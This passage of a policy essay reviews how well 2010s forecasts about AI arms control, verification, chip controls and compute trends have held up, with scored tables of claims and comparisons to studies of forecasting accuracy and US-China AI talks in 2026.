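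The channel still lacks most of what would make it useful. The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) listed the gaps in October. The two sides have no shared definition of a major risk and have not settled which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, or what happens if it fails to report. A Chinese official involved in the talks told the account that time had been short and that the next round would address specific problems. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

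Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda. He expected the dialogue to cover sharing methods for testing models as well as direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be a step towards verification, because inspectors can't check whether a model passed a test until both sides agree on the test.

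Trump and Xi were far apart on AI at the summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in major military actions, but AsiaOne's account of his interview mentions no way to verify compliance. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

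An alert channel is still worth having because a quick explanation could prevent retaliation if an AI system escapes its developer's control or attacks a foreign network by accident. But each government chooses what to report, so the channel does not protect against concealment.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a joint paper by American, Chinese and European researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims, and how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. It describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more testing and discussion with governments and companies. This work could be the start of what Maas calls an epistemic community, like the one behind the 1972 missile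 defence treaty, but nobody has shown that the American or Chinese government intends to act on it.

### Calls to pace development

In 2026, pressure also came from AI companies' own staff and leaders. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. States would need the ability to slow down before they could agree on when to use it.

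ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. Altman wrote that American competitive pressure didn't justify recklessness. Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would put outside evaluators in laboratories and let the government block risky training. The law might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape rules in their own favour.

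That suspicion is reasonable, since rules can burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's own models. A wait of 90 days is less than half the seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models, so the United States could probably wait that long without a treaty and stay ahead. Many such waits would erase its lead, and a single company that waited alone would likely lose its lead after one, because its American rivals are only weeks behind.

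The United States could therefore use domestic law to test some of the instruments before any treaty exists. Evaluators inside laboratories would learn which records they need, which ones companies refuse to share, and how easily a developer could mislead them. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes with companies among the steps that would make verification more reliable. A domestic regime can't show how inspections would work against a hostile government, but it could reveal simpler failures at little expense.

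The larger obstacle is still rivalry between the two governments. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable in their competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump said that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

### The verdicts

Dafoe's technical and political forecasts should be judged separately. So far he seems to have been right that verification would be difficult, and the technical work he hoped for has produced designs and prototypes but no working system.

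| Claim | Who made it | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development has few if any physical markers | Allen and Chan | Technical | Failed for frontier models; held for small ones |
| Monitors will struggle to judge a weapon's AI without direct access | Allen and Chan | Technical | Held, and even direct access proves little once the owner can change the software |
| Checking an AI agreement needs extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers | Shulman and Armstrong | Technical | Untested: plans for large-scale training need access to far fewer places, but no states have tried them |
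| Verification is harder for AI than for other technologies | Dafoe | Technical | Held in part: true of weapons and small models, less clear for large data centres |
| Technical work can make AI agreements easier to verify | Dafoe | Technical | Held in part: some components are on sale, but no complete system exists |
| An international agency for AI safety standards is feasible | Dafoe | Political | Untested: the major powers have made no serious joint attempt, and Trump opposes global regulation |
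| Cooperation is likelier if rivals see a strong shared interest and trust each other | Dafoe | Political | Held in part: a dialogue followed growing concern about accidents in 2026, but neither side accepted a limit that the other can check |

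## Which kinds of reasoning produced the accurate forecasts

With verdicts on 52 claims, we can compare the kinds of reasoning that forecasters used in the 2010s. Some deduced everything from one property of AI, usually that software can be copied freely. Others relied on an analogy with one earlier technology, or identified the scarcest physical input and asked who controlled it. Some extended a measured trend, with or without assuming a ceiling. Some declared a political outcome inevitable or impossible, and a few divided the question by stage or use before forecasting. Seven claims fit none of these descriptions.

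| Reasoning | Author and year | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | Allen and Chan, 2017 | Powerful AI costs under $1 million to build | Held in part |
| One property | Allen and Chan, 2017 | Leaked copies are nearly free | Held |
| One property | Allen and Chan, 2017 | More actors develop AI than nuclear or aerospace technology | Held in part |
| One property | Allen and Chan, 2017 | AI development has few physical markers | Held in part |
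| One property | Allen and Chan, 2017 | Monitors struggle to judge a weapon's AI from outside | Held |
| One property | Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Checking an agreement needs extremely intrusive monitoring | Untested |
| One property | Future of Life Institute letter, 2015 | Autonomous weapons become cheap and ubiquitous | Held in part |
| One property | Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018 | Limits on the spread of code do not fully succeed | Held |
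| One property | Center for Data Innovation, 2018 | Foreign firms take over restricted sales | Held in part |
| Analogy: aircraft | Allen and Chan, 2017 | Preventing wider military use of AI is likely impossible | Held |
| Analogy: Kalashnikovs | Future of Life Institute letter, 2015 | Autonomous weapons reach terrorists | Untested |
| Analogy: blinding lasers | Campaigners, from 2015 | States can achieve a ban or a norm | Held in part |
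| Analogy: blinding lasers | Campaigners, from 2015 | An early ban can hold | Untested |
| Analogy: nuclear weapons | Maas, 2019 | Norms slow the spread of military AI | Untested |
| Analogy: nuclear weapons | Maas, 2019 | Organised experts help start arms control | Held in part |
| Analogy: nuclear weapons | Maas, 2019 | Military AI stays prone to accidents | Untested |
| Scarce input | *Slowing Moore's Law*, 2012 | Chip manufacturing stays concentrated | Held |
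| Scarce input | Hwang, 2018 | Hardware is easier to control than software or data | Held |
| Scarce input | Hwang, 2018 | Rivalry over AI becomes rivalry over chips | Held |
| Scarce input | Hwang, 2018 | Computing power replaces data in some fields | Held |
| Scarce input | Flynn, 2020 | Equipment controls constrain who makes the best chips | Held |
| Scarce input | Flynn, 2020 | Controlling chips first leads the target to make its own | Untested |
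| Scarce input | Khan, 2019 | China has no competitive lithography industry by the end of 2029 | Untested |
| Scarce input | Khan, 2019 | Without foreign equipment, China falls back to 90 nanometres | Untested |
| Scarce input | Khan and Flynn, 2020 | A joint embargo nearly rules out advanced Chinese factories | Untested |
| Scarce input | Lee, 2018 | Data becomes the decisive input | Failed |
| Trend, no ceiling | Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI, and Brockman, 2018 | Compute keeps growing at the 2012–2018 rate for years | Held in part |
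| Trend with ceiling | Carey, 2018 | The 3.4-month trend lasts 3.5 to 10 years at most | Held |
| Trend with ceiling | Carey, 2018 | One experiment costs a company at most $20 billion | Untested |
| Trend with ceiling | Lohn and Musser, 2022 | The 3.4-month trend breaks by early 2025 | Held |
| Trend with ceiling | Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Progress comes from efficiency more than compute | Failed |
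| Political certainty | Future of Life Institute letter, 2015 | An arms race follows if a major power pushes ahead | Held |
| Political certainty | Heritage Foundation, 2017 | States cannot achieve a ban | Held |
| Political certainty | Ackerman, 2015 | A ban would not keep the weapons from existing | Untested |
| Political certainty | Industry commenters, 2018–19 | AI cannot be subject to export controls | Failed |
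| Political certainty | Internet Association, 2019 | Broad controls on AI software are futile | Untested |
| Divided question | Hwang, 2018 | The best models come from a few data centres | Held |
| Divided question | Hwang, 2018 | Inference spreads to ordinary devices | Held |
| Divided question | Scharre, 2019 | Governments can't keep AI as a whole from spreading | Held |
| Divided question | Scharre, 2019 | States can limit some military uses | Untested |
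| Divided question | Simpson, 2015 | A ban might hold for high-end weapons but not cheap ones | Untested |
| Divided question | Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018 | AI automates targeted phishing within five years | Held in part |
| Divided question | Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018 | AI automates much of hacking within five years | Held in part |
| Divided question | Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018 | Criminals and propagandists use AI forgeries within five years | Held in part |
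| Divided question | Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018 | Terrorists use AI-guided drones or swarms within five years | Failed |
| None of these | Future of Life Institute letter, 2015 | Autonomous weapons are feasible within years | Held |
| None of these | Bostrom, 2016 | Openness makes the race closer | Held in part |
| None of these | Danzig, 2018 | A shared interest in avoiding accidents supports agreements | Held in part |
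| None of these | Dafoe, 2018 | Verification is harder for AI than for other technologies | Held in part |
| None of these | Dafoe, 2018 | Technical work makes agreements easier to verify | Held in part |
| None of these | Dafoe, 2018 | An international safety standards agency is feasible | Untested |
| None of these | Dafoe, 2018 | Shared interest and trust make cooperation likelier | Held in part |

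The table lists a claim as held in part if the verdict depends on how the claim is read, unless it failed on every reading that can be checked so far. Sorting claims by reasoning also takes judgement. For example, Allen and Chan use an analogy with aircraft in their claim about military AI, but they also call a political outcome close to impossible.

### Reasoning from software and from earlier weapons

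Allen and Chan derived five claims mainly from the fact that AI is software. They were right that copying a finished model costs almost nothing. But three of the five claims hold only for small or older models and fail at the frontier, because a model that is cheap to copy can still be expensive to produce. The Center for Data Innovation made a similar mistake when it expected foreign firms to take over sales that American firms lost. That may be true of code, but Huawei could not make enough chips to replace the American ones.

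Their claim that monitors would struggle to judge a weapon's AI without direct access is the counterexample. It held without qualification, and the property they reasoned from was enough to settle the question.

Analogies led people to different conclusions about restricting autonomous weapons. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Allen and Chan treated this as a warning, because states lost interest in restraint once they saw what aircraft could do, and both sides bombed from the air in the First World War. Campaigners instead cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and hoped for a similar ban on autonomous weapons. So far aircraft have been the better match, since armies gain far more from autonomy than they would from blinding people. Neither analogy was enough to show this without a separate judgement about military usefulness.

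Four of the seven claims based on analogy are still untested, two of them because they describe what would happen under treaties that do not exist. Allen and Chan's claim is the only one of the seven that has fully held up.

### Reasoning from scarce inputs and measured trends

Forecasters who looked for the scarcest input have the best record, with five of their six testable claims holding up. Hwang, for example, asked who designed the chips, who made them and where. Chip factories are slow and expensive to build, so an accurate description of the industry is likely to stay accurate for a while.

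This reasoning was worse at predicting the effects of scarcity. It explains why China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but few people would have inferred from it that Chinese models would be only about seven months behind. It also applies little to cheap drones, whose chips are easy to get. Its boldest claims are untested, and SMIC's progress from 14 to 7 nanometres under a partial embargo does not support them.

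A forecaster can also pick the wrong input. Kai-Fu Lee looked for the input that would separate strong companies from weak ones and chose data, but anyone with enough chips could use the text that mattered most.

Extrapolating a trend predicted the direction of change well but its speed badly. Amodei and Hernandez had about six years of data, ending in an unusually large training run. OpenAI warned that past trends were "not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue", but Brockman still predicted it would continue for another five years.

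The same trend can also support opposite conclusions. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* noted that people commonly read OpenAI's data as a sign that extremely capable systems would come sooner, and argued that it could just as easily mean they would come later. If getting from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times more computation, progress might slow once developers can no longer afford such growth.

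Including limits on spending helped make Carey's forecast accurate. He also stated a starting cost and a range for how fast computation would get cheaper, and he added that the trend could last much more than a decade only if the economy grew at least tenfold a year. Because he listed his assumptions, readers can see that his spending limits now look too low, even though his conclusion held.

Lohn and Musser are the counterexample. They used ceilings but got their second claim wrong, because they mistook the end of one growth rate for the end of rapid growth.

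### Political certainty and divided questions

Two confident political forecasts have held, the Heritage Foundation's about a ban and the 2015 letter's about an arms race. Both in effect predicted that great powers would keep competing, which they usually do. But neither would have helped a reader foresee what would drive events or what might change them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has driven the race more than any weapons programme the letter's signatories had in mind. The Heritage forecast could fail as soon as the major powers join a treaty.

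The commenters who told the US Commerce Department that AI could not be subject to export controls were just as certain, but the department restricted AI chips less than four years later.

Because Hwang considered training and inference separately, he could predict that training would concentrate in a few data centres while inference spread to ordinary devices, and both happened. Scharre distinguished between uses of AI. He saw nothing "intrinsically concerning" about armies adopting AI, any more than computers or electricity, but worried about specific applications such as autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear operations. He could therefore expect AI to spread and still think states might limit some uses. AI has spread as he expected, but his view on limits is untested.

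But dividing a question into parts is not enough to predict when things will happen. Brundage, Avin and colleagues separated phishing, hacking, forgery and drones, but used the same five-year horizon for all of them. The predicted phishing and forgery arrived roughly on time, and the predicted hacking arrived about two and a half years late. The forecast about terrorists using AI-guided drones failed, probably because ordinary piloted drones were good enough.

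### How easily the count moves

The next table gives each claim one point if it held and half a point if it held in part, as the State of AI Report does. It leaves out untested claims. The last two columns show each score recalculated, first without one author and then without one doubtful verdict.

| Reasoning | Held | In part | Failed | Untested | Score | Without one author | Without one doubtful verdict |
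|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 of 8 | Allen and Chan: 2 of 3 | Nearly free copies: 4.5 of 7 |
| Analogy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 of 3 | Allen and Chan: 1 of 2 | Ban or norm: 1.5 of 2 |
| Scarce input | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 6 | Hwang: 2 of 3 | Decisive data: 5 of 5 |
| Trend | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 of 4 | Lohn and Musser: 1.5 of 2 | Growth at the old rate: 2 of 3 |
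| Political certainty | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 | Industry commenters: 2 of 2 | Arms race: 1 of 2 |
| Divided question | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 of 7 | Brundage, Avin and colleagues: 3 of 3 | AI as a whole spreads: 3.5 of 6 |
| None of these | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 of 6 | Dafoe: 2 of 3 | Openness and racing: 3 of 5 |
| All claims | 17 | 16 | 4 | 15 | 25 of 37 | Hwang: 20 of 32 | |

The scarce-inputs group scores 83%, and every other group scores between 58% and 69%. That lead depends on Hwang, who made three of the group's five successful claims. Without his claims, the score falls to 67%, the same as for analogies and political certainty. Lee's claim fits the group loosely because data isn't a physical input, and dropping only that claim raises the score to 100%. The score for divided questions rises to 100% without the claims by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, and falls to 50% without Hwang's.

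The sample is small and was chosen in hindsight. Its 37 testable claims come from about two dozen writers and groups, and claims by the same writer are not independent. All five of Hwang's claims held, but a sample chosen in hindsight is likely to favour writers like him. These numbers are too weak to rank the six kinds of reasoning. The explanations for individual errors are better evidence, especially since three of Allen and Chan's claims all failed at the frontier.

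### Studies of long-range forecasts

The closest comparison is Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts that looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Their average accuracy was 0.76, based on 637 assessments by ten graders. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

Kott and Perconti's test was easier than the one the 2015 letter faced. They counted a forecast as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world, even if armies had not widely adopted it. The letter did well by that standard, because autonomous weapons were feasible within years. Its forecasts about who would have them were less accurate or can't yet be judged. This fits Kott and Perconti's view that forecasters should treat technology and politics separately.

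The gap in accuracy between forecasts about information technology and those about physical technology seems to conflict with the good record of forecasts about chips. The likely reason is that many of the physical forecasts behind that gap concerned new inventions, such as laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, while the chip forecasts mostly said that existing factories would stay hard to copy.

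Accuracy rates vary widely in the other studies that Kott and Perconti summarise. Albright found that about 80% of 1967 forecasts about computing and communications for the year 2000 were right, against less than half in other fields, and suggested that steady trends in computing were already visible in 1967. Fye and colleagues found a success rate of only 14% for forecasts made 11 or more years ahead, compared with 38% to 39% for shorter ones. They counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. Much of the debate over AI control gave no dates, so its forecasts can't be scored this way.

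The studies also score only the predictions people made, so they miss developments that nobody predicted, a limitation Kott and Perconti acknowledge. For example, none of the 52 claims here anticipated the fibre-optic cables that let Ukrainian drone pilots avoid jamming.

Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could learn much from studies of past forecasts. He commissioned one himself and still found the results hard to interpret. Very few such studies can show what made forecasts accurate, and most lack a simple baseline for judging how hard the forecasts were. The same problem applies here, since Hwang may have been right because he knew the chip industry well rather than because of his method.

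The State of AI Report's annual predictions have deadlines. Of the 59 it had graded by July 2026, those about industry scored 75% with half credit for partly correct predictions, research 63%, hardware 44% and geopolitics 38%. There were only four geopolitical forecasts, so that last figure is weak evidence. The report found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction, which was also true of the misses by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. Confident political forecasts were more successful in the 2010s, but predicting that great powers won't sign a treaty is much easier than naming an event that will happen within a year.

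### Organised forecasts of AI

In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy sought precise AI forecasts by commissioning 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus's community forecast earned a Brier score of 0.207, modestly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

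Results published since 2025 show that forecasters underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, including AI. The 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, such as reductions in the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

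Individual forecasters in that tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extension. Trend extension looks better here than in the 2.5 points out of 4 above, though many of the tournament's questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. OpenAI's compute trend tracked a fast-growing quantity and had only a short history.

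Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and worried about AI's risks. The results are close to a direct test of trend forecasting over one year.

| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
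| Machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

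People were good at predicting test scores and worse at predicting how the world would respond. The large error on hacking seems to come partly from forecasters who ignored the existing trend. On revenue, many forecasters extended a trend of doubling or tripling each year, but actual growth was nearly fivefold. This fits the pattern from the 2010s, when people predicted the technology better than its consequences.

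Experts still underestimated AI at the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, though the test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

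AI systems are now strong forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 entries ranked above superforecasters in early results on questions drawn from datasets. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that professional forecasters still beat bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, in which ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions. Dataset questions are about how a measured quantity will change, so they resemble trend forecasting more than forecasting whether states will agree to a limit.

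### Longer scenarios and one model of good practice

A detailed scenario from August 2021 can be compared with the 2010s predictions. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, described each year up to 2026 by asking what the technology made possible next. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026) reviews the result. Kokotajlo foresaw AI agents and a US–China fight over chips, though he placed the fight in 2024, two years too late. He expected new chip factories sooner than they came and far more AI propaganda than appeared. He was wrong about the factories because he overestimated how fast a scarce physical input grows, which is what the hardware writers understood best.

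*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, made a different error about spread. It predicted that open-weight models would fade, and expected secrecy at the leading companies to matter more than it has. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates the open-weight prediction as clearly wrong, three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, and the other four as undecided.

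In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reviewed *AI 2027*, a scenario it had published in April 2025, by comparing each number in it with what had happened. Overall, progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

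Several choices make this review unusually useful. The project published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its result, so outsiders can redo the calculations. It disclosed an error in one of its original graphs and gave the pace for coding tasks both with the error (0.66) and without it (1.04). It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, although averaging the individual predictions would have produced a higher figure, 75%. It also acknowledged that some descriptive predictions were easy because they were already true when it published them.

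The project still graded itself, and a review after less than a year can't show how well the project's methods work over a decade. It could only guess that no leading company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's, and the same uncertainty will affect later checks of the hardware view.
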